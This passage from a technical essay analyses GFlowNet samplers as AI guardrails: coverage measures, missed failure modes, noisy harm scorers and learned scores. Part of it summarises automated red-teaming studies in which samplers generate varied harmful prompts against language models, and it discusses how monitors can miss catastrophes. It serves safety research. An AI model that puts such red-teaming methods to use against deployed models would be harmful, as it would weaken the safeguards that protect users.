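Retraining the tested model makes the old prompts harmless. In contrast, repeatedly proposing a cracked rotor doesn't change how plausible the data make it. A program can, however, lower a hypothesis's reward during the search once the sampler has found it.

If the program divides the rewards of the cracked rotor and the cracked casing by 100, the jammed valve's share of the target rises from 6.2 to 28 percent, so a search that matched the new target would find the valve much sooner. The loose bolt and the worn bearing would together take 69 percent of the draws until the program discounted them too.

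Discounting hypotheses changes the target, so its partition function is no longer the probability of harm. The sum of the rewards falls from 0.0161 to 0.0036, and an operator who read that sum as the risk would report 0.36 percent instead of 1.61 percent. The program therefore has to store every discounted hypothesis separately with its full reward. Adding back the reward withheld from the rotor and the casing restores the correct total. The store also has to survive any reset of the sampler, because a sampler trained on the discounted target learns to avoid the catastrophes that are most important for the guardrail to retain.

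Discounting single hypotheses doesn't generalize the way retraining does. A language model that learns to refuse one prompt will usually refuse similar ones. But if the cracked rotor hypothesis came in 10,000 near-identical versions, discounting 100 of them would leave 99 percent of the reward in place, so a discount has to cover whole regions of similar hypotheses.

### Penalties on regions

*MetaDNS* (Du, Nam and colleagues, 2026) applies such a discount to models of magnets and alloys, using a technique from physics and chemistry called metadynamics. The designer chooses a coarse summary of each object, such as the fraction of gold atoms in a copper-gold alloy. The program adds a penalty at the summary values of the sampler's draws, trains the sampler on the penalized target, and repeats. Each addition is smaller where the penalty is already high, so the penalties settle.

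If a region holds a share p of the original target, the sampler ends up visiting it roughly in proportion to p^(1/γ), where γ is a setting above 1. With γ = 4, a region holding one part in 10,000 of the target would get about 9 percent of the draws if one other region held the rest. The program then weights each draw by the exponential of its region's penalty, which restores the original proportions if the sampler matches the penalized target. If it doesn't, Du and colleagues can instead weight each draw by its reward divided by the sampler's probability of producing it, provided that probability can be computed.

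This effectively tempers each region's total and leaves the proportions within the region unchanged. It is safer than a low power on plausibility because splitting a far-fetched idea into thousands of versions within one region doesn't increase the idea's share.

The choice of regions determines what the search can find. If the pump's regions are defined by broken component, a cracked casing alone falls in the same region as a cracked casing with a jammed valve. The penalty on the first would then also push the sampler away from the second. Du and colleagues recommend summaries that distinguish the system's stable states, which is hard to do for catastrophes nobody has found yet.

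### Training the next sampler on the remainder

Boosted GFlowNets need no regions. The program trains one sampler, freezes it, and estimates how much of each hypothesis's reward that sampler already accounts for, by averaging Z · P_F(τ) / P_B(τ|h) over backward paths. It then trains a second sampler on the remaining reward. If a pump sampler misses only the jammed valve, the remaining reward is all on that valve, as it was for ACE's explorer. Choosing between the two samplers in proportion to their Z values restores the original target, and the frozen samplers serve as the store.

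Adding samplers reduced the distance from the target by a factor of five or six on two small grids and by about a quarter on a third. Results on a peptide design task were less consistent. At the highest exploration noise, two samplers found about 60,000 distinct peptides with high predicted activity, compared with 5,000 for a single GFlowNet. At a lower noise level, the counts were about 114,000 and 70,000 respectively, but the standard deviations were too large to separate them. A variant of the loss that adds the frozen sampler's share to the new one's, instead of subtracting it from the reward, found only about 160 such peptides at the highest noise.

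When the frozen sampler gives a hypothesis too much weight, the subtraction leaves a negative remainder, which has no logarithm, so the program has to replace it with a tiny positive number. Each new sampler also adds computation, because training has to run the backward policies of all the earlier ones. For a guardrail, the remainder would also differ for every action.

None of these methods helps much until the search finds its first catastrophe. Younis and colleagues use a classifier to divide the reward among many GFlowNets, so that each specializes in a different region. On a grid with a few tiny, distant peaks, adding networks didn't help, because the difficulty was reaching any peak at all. Only an evolutionary method that randomly alters copies of a network found every peak, and only with up to eight networks.

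### Measuring coverage

A sampler for the faster pump never proposes the jammed valve but is otherwise exact. Different measures rate it very differently:

| Measure | Perfect sampler | Sampler without the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Known modes found | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Chance that two draws differ | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Reverse KL divergence (own draws) | 0 | 0.064 nats |
| Effective sample size (own draws) | 100% | 100% |
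| Forward KL divergence (target draws) | 0 | Infinite |
| Missing share of the target | 0 | 6.2% |

Counting modes requires a list of them. Benchmark designers have one because they wrote the reward, but a guardrail's operator knows only the catastrophes that someone has already described. A count also ignores how often the sampler proposes each mode. Younis and colleagues count the distinct modes found at any point in training, so a mode counts even if the final sampler has almost stopped proposing it. Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond ELBOs*, propose a score between 0 and 1 that reaches 1 when the sampler spreads its draws evenly over the known modes. A perfect sampler for the pump would score below 1 because the correct shares range from 5.6 to 56 percent, but the paper also gives a version for targets with unequal modes.

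Distance between draws is one measure of variety, but Yun and colleagues found that prompts could be far apart by a standard measure of text similarity and still belong to one kind of harm. They therefore sorted prompts into the 11 harm categories plus "harmless" and measured how often two prompts fell into different categories. The table applies the same idea to the pump. But a sampler that never draws the valve and splits its draws evenly among the other four explanations would score 0.75, better than the perfect sampler's 0.62.

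### Divergences from the sampler's own draws

The reverse KL divergence is the precision gap from the previous section. The sampler gives each of the four explanations it proposes 161/151 times the correct probability, so the divergence is log(161/151) ≈ 0.064 nats. In general, a sampler that omits a share m of the target and is otherwise exact has a reverse KL divergence of −log(1−m), which is only 0.69 nats when it omits half of the target.

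The effective sample size is even less informative here. It depends on how much the ratio of reward to sampling probability varies between draws, and for this sampler the ratio is constant. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) built a sampler that reproduces one of eight bell-shaped peaks exactly and omits the other seven. Its effective sample size was 99 percent, although it missed 87 percent of the target.

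An operator can't compute the reverse KL divergence without knowing the true Z, but can compute the average of log(reward / sampling probability) over the sampler's own draws, which is at most log Z. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) warns that a high average can hide missed modes. In a test by Choi and colleagues on 40 peaks in two dimensions, a sampler trained on its own draws scored −2.29 and one with the weighted buffer scored −2.37, a difference within the variation between runs. Averaging the same quantity over draws from the target instead gives an upper limit on log Z. This limit was 273 for the first sampler and 0.88 for the second, which indicates that the first had missed modes.

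### Divergences that need draws from the target

The forward KL divergence, or coverage gap, is infinite for the pump sampler, but estimating it requires samples from the target distribution. Blessing and colleagues had such samples for only five of their twelve benchmark targets.

Distances that compare two sets of samples have the same problem, and they also need a rule for how far apart two objects are, such as a cracked rotor and a loose bolt. An operator could compute the forward divergence exactly in a hypothesis space small enough to list, but a sampler that covers the small space may still miss modes in the large one.

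A possible substitute is to compare two estimates of Z, but looking through draws from the plain posterior for dangerous hypotheses would be quicker. Xu proves that a sampler's own estimate averages to Z times the share of the target it reaches, which is 0.0151 for the pump instead of 0.0161. The average harm score of plain-posterior draws could provide an independent estimate. But making that estimate precise enough to reveal a 6 percent gap takes roughly 38,000 draws, and the jammed valve would appear in about 38 of them.

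The comparison also fails to detect when a sampler reaches every mode but divides its draws among them in the wrong proportions. Xu built samplers with this fault, and the comparison found nothing missing even when 64 percent of the target was misallocated. The effective sample size, however, fell to 14 percent in that case. Each check can detect failures that the other misses, so an operator should run both.

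### Searching for what the sampler lacks

Xu argues that detecting a missing mode is easier than repairing the sampler, because a single point in the missed region is enough to detect it. Xu's check runs an optimizer from many random starting points and estimates the weight of each peak from its height and curvature. It then compares that weight with the share of the sampler's draws nearest that peak. On three artificial targets, the check took 2.7 percent as much computation as training and estimated the missing share to within 0.002 on two of them and 0.02 on the third.

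Hypotheses have no curvature, but the one-path check for seeds would work on dangerous hypotheses from any outside source.

Such a check can reveal a missing mode, but Xu proves that no finite number of evaluations can certify coverage, since a mode may lie where none of them landed. If each random start has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a mode, 1,024 starts miss it 90 percent of the time. When they do, enlarging the search from 256 starts to 1,024 reveals nothing new, so the search wrongly appears to have converged.

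The heaviest modes can be hard to find. On a cluster of 13 atoms at higher temperatures, 500 starts captured only 3 to 4 percent of the weight that 6,000 starts found. Xu had to abandon the assumption that the heavy modes would be easy to reach.

### Planted catastrophes

An operator can test coverage by leaving some known catastrophes out of the seeds and checking whether the trained sampler still finds them. The program applies the same one-path check to each withheld catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe counts as found if the sampler gives it at least half of the correct probability. If the sampler finds all 50 withheld catastrophes, the operator can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 6 percent of catastrophes of that kind.

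The phrase "of that kind" limits the result considerably, because the withheld catastrophes come from accident reports and fault catalogues, and the ones nobody has described are probably longer and harder to build. Scoring every pair of faults by computer gives a less biased test set because it doesn't depend on what people have thought of, but it is practical only for small combinations.

The program should also withhold whole families of similar hypotheses. If it withholds "cracked casing and jammed relief valve" but keeps "cracked casing and relief valve stuck shut" as a seed, the test measures little more than copying.

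Withholding catastrophes from training makes the tested sampler worse than it could be, so the operator would want to train the deployed one on all of them. One solution is to train five samplers, each without a different fifth of the seeds, and then a sixth on all the seeds for deployment. Testing the first five evaluates the training method, but gives weaker evidence about the sixth, which may have lost a mode that the other five kept.

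### Actions the sampler has never seen

All these measures apply to one action at a time. Suppose an AI system proposes to close the pump's outlet, which causes harm with probability 0.9 if the relief valve is jammed and 0.001 otherwise. A sampler that never samples the jammed valve misses 47 percent of the target for this action, compared with 6.2 percent for the faster pump and almost nothing for the postponed oil change. If the training actions resemble the last two, nothing in training shows that the omission matters.

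A test therefore needs actions that the sampler has never trained on, and choosing them at random makes the test too easy. If training includes speeding the pump up by 10 and 20 percent, a test at 15 percent only checks interpolation. Withholding whole types of action, such as everything that involves closing a line, is closer to what a guardrail would face. The operator should look at the worst actions as well as the average, because many actions like the oil change would bring the average close to zero.

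The test is practical if a program reuses one store of plausible hypotheses for every withheld action. For each action, the program rescores the hypotheses for harm and checks whether the sampler gives enough probability to the few that score highest. With 1,000 hypotheses and 500 actions, that takes 500,000 harm scores. The test would catch the jammed valve if the store contained it.

The nearest published evidence is a transfer test by Yun and colleagues, who collected prompts by attacking one small model and used them to train nine larger models to refuse. Trained on prompts from Active Attacks, the larger models safely handled 97.5 to 99.4 percent of attacks, depending on the model, compared with 56 to 99.7 percent when trained on the plain GFlowNet's prompts. This suggests that a more varied collection protects better in new settings. But the test attacks also came from attackers trained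 against the same small model, so the result is little evidence about weaknesses that only the larger models have. For a guardrail, the equivalent of such a weakness would be a dangerous hypothesis that matters for the new action but for none of the actions used in training.

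## When the harm score is noisy or learned

A program can estimate s(h,x) by simulating the action under the hypothesis or by using a trained network, and both methods make errors. An error in the score directly changes the target, because a score that is twice its true value doubles the hypothesis's reward.

The relative error in the harm score is therefore what matters. If the scorer adds 0.01 to the cracked rotor's harm score of 0.6, the rotor's share of the draws rises from 55.9 to 56.3 percent. If it adds 0.01 to the loose bolt's score of 0.001, the bolt's share rises from 5.6 to 39 percent, and Z(x) rises from 1.6 to 2.5 percent. The bolt is by far the most plausible explanation, so even a small absolute overestimate of its harm takes many draws away from the dangerous explanations.

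The training loss has the same asymmetry, because trajectory balance uses log s. If the sampler was exact before the mistake, the rotor mistake produces a loss of 0.0003 and the bolt mistake produces a loss of 5.75.

### Scores that vary from one evaluation to the next

If the scorer gives a hypothesis the same wrong score every time, the sampler learns the wrong target, and the loss can still reach zero. When the score varies between evaluations, the sampler learns the mean of log s, because its loss is a squared error in log s. Suppose a program simulates the action once each time a hypothesis comes up in training, and the result is 0.9 half the time and 0.01 the other half. The average score is 0.455, but the mean of log 0.9 and log 0.01 is −2.36, which corresponds to a score of 0.095.

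This is the geometric mean, the square root of 0.9 × 0.01. It is lower than the ordinary average whenever the score varies. *GFlowNet Foundations* noted the effect in 2021, and *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* proves that a sampler trained on a random reward R draws in proportion to exp(E[log R]), where E is the average over the randomness.

The sampler would propose this hypothesis at just over a fifth of the correct rate. The loss on it would never fall below 5.06, the variance of log s. A path with a tenth of its correct probability has about the same loss, so an operator can't tell the two cases apart from the loss alone.

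The red-teaming reward of Lee and colleagues has this property by design, because it averages log scores over five responses. At their harm power of 10, the fivefold gap becomes a factor of more than six million. That may suit a search for prompts that work reliably, but a guardrail needs the ordinary average of the scores, because that is the probability of harm.

The table shows how much damage this could do in the pump example. Each simulated run scores 1 if it ends in harm and 0.001 if it doesn't, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

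| Explanation | Probability of harm | Correct share | Geometric mean score | Learned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose mounting bolt | 0.001 | 5.6% | 0.0010 | 18.3% |
| Worn bearing | 0.02 | 9.9% | 0.0011 | 1.9% |
| Cracked rotor | 0.6 | 55.9% | 0.063 | 19.1% |
| Cracked casing | 0.9 | 22.4% | 0.50 | 40.5% |
| Casing and relief valve | 1.0 | 6.2% | 1.0 | 20.2% |

The rotor loses the most, because four runs in ten end safely and each safe run sharply lowers the mean of the logarithms. The partition function falls to less than a third of the true probability of harm. The result also depends on the arbitrary 0.001, and replacing it with 0.000001 would cut the rotor's share to 2.9 percent.

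The simplest remedy is to average the scores before taking the logarithm. With five runs per evaluation, this raises the rotor's effective score from 0.063 to 0.53, close to the correct 0.6. The worn bearing's effective score is still only 0.0017 instead of 0.02, because nine times in ten none of the five runs ends in harm. When harm is unlikely under a hypothesis, the number of runs must be much larger than 1 divided by the probability of harm, so the bearing needs hundreds.

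Another remedy is to have the sampler generate the simulated run along with the hypothesis. The reward for the pair is the hypothesis's plausibility times the probability of the run, multiplied by 1 if the run ends in harm and by a tiny constant otherwise. This reward isn't random, and the share of draws containing the rotor is correct. However, the sampler must search a much larger space, and the program must be able to compute the probability of each run.

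*Distributional GFlowNets* changes the network itself, replacing each learned flow (the amount of reward that passes through a construction step) with a distribution described by its quantiles. The sampler can then choose its steps by the average flow, which approximately restores the ordinary mean, or by part of the distribution. In one test on a grid where some regions occasionally gave a very low reward, a version that used only the lowest tenth of possible rewards entered those regions least often and still found all the safe modes. A guardrail is meant to find harm, so its designer would favour the upper quantiles instead, but that version is untested.

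### A floor makes the errors smaller

Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, derives limits on the damage from noisy rewards. If small random errors with variance σ² and an average of zero affect the rewards of N objects, and the sampler learns the resulting target exactly, then the expected KL divergence from the correct target is at most

```
(σ²/2) · ( 1/R_min² + N/Z² )
```

where R_min is the smallest reward. Yu therefore recommends adding a small constant to every reward.

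The limit depends on the smallest reward, which is practically zero in a space of programs, so it is useless in this form. Adding a constant to every reward would shift much of the target's probability to refuted hypotheses. But the harm score and its error are both multiplied by the hypothesis's plausibility, so the plausibility cancels from the relative error, and the limit depends on the smallest harm score instead.

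The constant c that mixes in the plain posterior acts on this quantity. The error of 0.01 in the bolt's score raises the bolt's weight by 58 percent with c = 0.0161 and elevenfold without c. Yu's other bounds grow faster, as 1/R_min⁴, but they apply to a loss that subtracts 1 from the ratio of the two sides and squares the result. With the logarithmic loss, a small error ε contributes about (ε/R)², so the fourth power probably overstates the problem.

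### Training without a partition function

Noise also disturbs the learned Z. Trajectory balance compares every path with the same Z, so a few bad rewards can shift it, and the wrong Z then distorts the updates on all the other paths. Kwon and colleagues, whose Stable-GFlowNet replaced the likelihood factor with a cut-off, also removed Z from the loss. A language model can write a given prompt in only one order, so the sampler's error on a prompt y is

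```
f(y) = log P_F(y) − log R(y)
```

If the sampler matches its target, f(y) equals −log Z for every prompt. The new loss takes two prompts and squares the difference between their errors:

```
Loss(y1, y2) = ( f(y1) − f(y2) )²
```

Z cancels, and this loss averaged over pairs of the sampler's own draws is twice the variance of f. It is therefore zero only if f is constant, in which case the sampler draws in proportion to reward, as with trajectory balance.

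For hypotheses, f would also subtract the log of the backward probability. The pairwise form suits a guardrail because it removes the need for a different Z(x) for every action, but both members of a pair must then belong to the same action. The guardrail would lose its running estimate of the probability of harm, though it could recover one by averaging the ratio of reward to sampling probability over its draws. The pairwise loss doesn't correct missing modes, because if a pump sampler's only error is omitting the jammed relief valve, the loss on its draws is zero.

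Comparing two noisy rewards doubles the variance of the noise. Kwon and colleagues ignore any pair whose log rewards differ by less than 0.5 (a factor of 1.65 in reward), because a gap that small may be noise. In the pump example, this would drop the comparison between the loose bolt (product 0.0009) and the jammed valve (0.0010). Both are still compared with the rotor, which fixes their proportions. Kwon and colleagues prove that the solution doesn't change as long as a chain of remaining comparisons links every pair of objects.

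They tested this on a small grid with four peaks, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the reward. Thresholds up to 2 worked well. A threshold of 3 slowed training, and larger ones broke the chains, so the sampler no longer converged.

The mask removes only some of the noise. If the scorer gives the loose bolt 0.011 instead of 0.001, its log reward moves by 2.4, which is well above the threshold, so the mask doesn't remove the error. Such low scores are rare in the red-teaming experiments, partly because the replay buffer excludes prompts with a reward below about 0.08.

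### Which change did the work

Stable-GFlowNet produced 134 distinct successful prompts, and the GFlowNet baseline produced 17. Both figures are averages over three runs, where the count for each run is the number of clusters of similar prompts among 1,024 draws. Further experiments separate the effects of the changes. The first table gives the number of distinct successful prompts under each reward.

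| Reward | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Harm score × likelihood | 14 | 20 |
| Harm score, cut-off on total likelihood | 65 | 78 |
| Harm score, cut-off on least likely words | 67 | 108 |

With the harm score alone, both samplers settled on unreadable strings, whose scores are too low to count as successes. The likelihood cut-off that worked best uses only the seven least likely words. A limit on the total likelihood penalizes long prompts and rare names, and it was more sensitive to the exact setting.

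The second table keeps the best reward and varies the loss.

| Loss | Distinct successful prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance with a learned Z | 67 | 85.8% |
| Batch mean in place of log Z | 106 | 91.4% |
| Batch median in place of log Z | 110 | 86.7% |
| Pairwise loss | 108 | 82.9% |
| Pairwise loss with the mask | 121 | 92.2% |

The cut-off gives the largest gain, from 14 to 67. Removing the learned Z adds about 40 more. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that using the batch's mean error works as well as comparing pairs, and they credit the mask with the remaining gain. But the mask's advantage over the batch mean is 15 prompts, and the full method's results had a standard deviation of about 13 across runs, so I'm not sure that the mask helps much.

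Kwon and colleagues' most useful test for a guardrail was to rescore the prompts with a second classifier not used in training. The success rate of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts stayed at about 93 percent, though the number of distinct prompts fell from 134 to 107. The success rate for Rainbow Teaming, an older method that fills a grid of topics and styles, fell from 66 to 2.3 percent. An operator could check dangerous hypotheses in the same way, although two scorers trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Kwon and colleagues say their method tolerates noise but doesn't correct the classifier's bias.

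### A scorer that predicts badly

*Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (Serruya and Katz, 2026) presents GRID, a GFlowNet that generates severe market scenarios. Its scorer is far weaker than a harm classifier. Each scenario consists of twelve monthly changes to six variables, such as trading volumes, a long-term interest rate and the VIX index of expected market volatility. A trained predictor forecasts the S&P 500's return over the following twelve months, and the reward is the size of the predicted loss, or zero if the forecast is a gain.

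GRID's reward doesn't include the likelihood of a scenario. Likelihood enters only through limits on each monthly change, which are taken from historical data. If the largest permitted move happens one month in a hundred and months are independent, twelve such moves in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁴, but GRID still weights that scenario by its predicted loss alone. In the notation of the tempered target, the plausibility power is zero inside the limits.

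Serruya and Katz tested GRID on the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 crash, with 30 random seeds for each method. For each crisis, they trained the predictor only on earlier data. Its R² was −0.48, 0.09 and −0.86 respectively, where 1 means perfect prediction and a negative value means that always guessing the average would have done better. Serruya and Katz point out that such values are normal in forecasting share returns and that weak predictors can still carry useful information.

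The table gives the median reward and, after the slash, the 90th-percentile reward. An ensemble of four models computed these rewards, so GRID couldn't score well merely by fitting the one network it trained on.

| Method | Dot-com | 2008 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 43.1 / 58.6 | 31.1 / 54.5 | 18.1 / 100 |
| REINFORCE | 32.0 / 65.6 | 19.4 / 57.1 | 24.3 / 98.5 |
| Soft Actor-Critic | 5.3 / 41.0 | 18.9 / 67.9 | 34.0 / 100 |
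| Sequential MCMC, best 200 of 2,000 | 26.0 / 30.5 | 29.6 / 34.2 | 42.7 / 49.0 |

GRID had the best median in two of the three crises, narrowly in 2008, and the worst in the third, where its scenarios split into a mild group and a very severe one. At the 90th percentile, it never ranked first alone and tied for first once. If the reward is read as a percentage, a reward of 100 would mean that the index loses all its value within a year. No predictor trained on real markets has had anything like that in its training data, so the forecasts for these scenarios probably mean very little.

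Its scenarios resembled the real crises more than the other methods' did in two of three cases, with average correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.43 between the generated and actual changes. These correlations are modest, and there is only one real path per crisis to compare with.

### More diversity from weaker predictors

Serruya and Katz argue that proportional sampling can tolerate a poor predictor because the sampler spreads out instead of concentrating on a spurious peak. To support this, they trained GRID with five kinds of predictor. The table gives the average reward and, after the slash, a diversity score based on the distance between scenarios.

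| Predictor | Dot-com | 2008 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 27.1 / 91 | 80.2 / 190 | 77.7 / 149 |
| Linear model | 81.0 / 98 | 24.9 / 166 | 38.6 / 83 |
| Gradient boosting | 12.0 / 113 | 5.5 / 195 | 6.2 / 216 |
| Random forest | 4.9 / 118 | 13.9 / 177 | 10.5 / 158 |
| Ensemble | 41.4 / 97 | 29.4 / 496 | 29.8 / 84 |

In the first and third crises, the two tree-based predictors, gradient boosting and the random forest, gave the lowest rewards and the most diverse scenarios. This pattern mostly did not hold in 2008, when the ensemble gave by far the most diverse scenarios and five times the reward of gradient boosting.

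Serruya and Katz interpret the pattern as exploration broadening when the signal weakens, but I think it mostly reflects lost signal. They report no accuracy for the individual predictors, so "weaker" means only that the predicted losses were smaller. Tree-based models give the same forecast for everything beyond the edge of their training data, so they can't extrapolate to enormous losses. A sampler that gets the same reward for many scenarios will spread over them, whether or not any is dangerous. The diversity score is also higher for flat predictors, because it shrinks as the gap between the highest and lowest reward widens.

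If the predictor gave every scenario the same score, GRID would sample evenly within its limits. The scenarios would be very diverse even though the predictor had contributed nothing. To show better coverage, one would need evidence that the additional scenarios are severe according to something more reliable than the predictor.

A harm-tilted sampler fails differently because its reward includes plausibility. If every explanation of the pump's vibration got the same harm score, the target would be the plain posterior, with 90 percent of the draws on the loose bolt. The chance that two draws differ would fall from 0.62 to 0.18. So whether a drop or a rise in diversity is the warning sign can depend on the sampler.

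### Learning the score while sampling

The scorers in these experiments stayed fixed while the samplers trained. A guardrail could instead improve a low-compute scorer as it runs, using a compute-intensive simulation of some of the sampler's hypotheses. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, analyse how quickly such a process can learn. The target is a base distribution times exp(βf), where f is an unknown score. In each of T rounds, the learner samples from the base tilted by g, its current guess at f, then observes a noisy value of f for what it drew and updates g.

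They measure performance by the sampling regret:

```
regret(T) = (1/β) · sum over rounds of KL( learner's distribution ‖ target )
```

Dividing by β puts the regret in the units of the score. Each term is the learner's shortfall in average score, after a penalty of 1/β per nat of each distribution's divergence from the base.

Regret in ordinary optimization, which looks for the single best option, typically grows as √T. The uncertainty about a score shrinks roughly as 1/√t after t observations, and the loss in each round is proportional to that uncertainty. Summing 1/√t over T rounds gives about 2√T, which is about 200 after 10,000 rounds.

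Sampling is more forgiving, because the KL divergence is flat near the correct answer. Let e = g − f be the error in the guess. The divergence is exactly

```
KL = β · E[e] + log E[ exp(−βe) ]
```

with averages over the learner's draws. For small errors, the logarithm is about −β·E[e] + (β²/2)·Var(e), so the first-order terms cancel and only (β²/2)·Var(e) remains. At β = 5, a typical error of 0.1 costs about 0.125 nats and an error of 0.05 costs about 0.031. The loss per round now shrinks as 1/t, and the sum grows as log T. After 10,000 rounds it is about 10, where optimization had 200.

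A stronger tilt makes the learning harder. For two methods, the bound, up to logarithmic factors, is

```
min( √(D·T), β·D )
```

where D measures how complicated the unknown score can be. The bound rises in proportion to β until β reaches √(T/D), and then levels off at the rate for optimization. With D = 100 and 10,000 rounds, that happens at β = 10.

The first method scores every option at the top of its plausible range. In each round, the second draws one scoring function from the learner's current beliefs and samples according to it. For other methods whose guesses stay within the plausible range, such as using the best current estimate, the bound is β·exp(βC)·D, where C is the width of the range of scores. Harm scores run from 0 to 1, so C = 1 and the extra factor exp(βC) is about 148 at β = 5 and 485 million at β = 20.

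The factor comes from underestimates. Suppose β is 10 and the evidence puts the cracked rotor's harm score between 0.1 and 0.7, while the true score is 0.6. A learner that guesses 0.1 gives the rotor a weight about 150 times too low, so it rarely draws the rotor and rarely gets to correct its guess. A learner that assumes 0.7 gives it a weight 2.7 times too high, draws it often, and soon learns the true score. Optimism in this sense means assuming the worst about harm, which suits a guardrail, but the guardrail would overstate the risk until the uncertainty shrinks.

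The same bounds hold for the KL divergence in the other direction, the coverage gap. But the analysis assumes that the learner can sample exactly from any tilted distribution it chooses. A neural sampler over hypotheses can't do this, so the bounds don't guarantee that it will cover every mode. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh present no experiments and leave approximate sampling to future work. Their analysis also doesn't cover a generator that exploits flaws in the scorer.

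For the harm-tilted target itself, the theory's score f is log s, with β = 1. Because log s has no lower limit, the theory applies only after adding a constant c = 0.0161 to s, which limits the range of log(s + c) to about 4.1 and the extra factor to at most 63. The noise must also average to zero in log s. Yes-or-no simulation results don't satisfy this condition, for the same reason that they led the sampler to a geometric mean. If the compute-intensive simulation itself always rates the jammed valve as harmless, the learner's uncertainty about that rating will shrink with every round.
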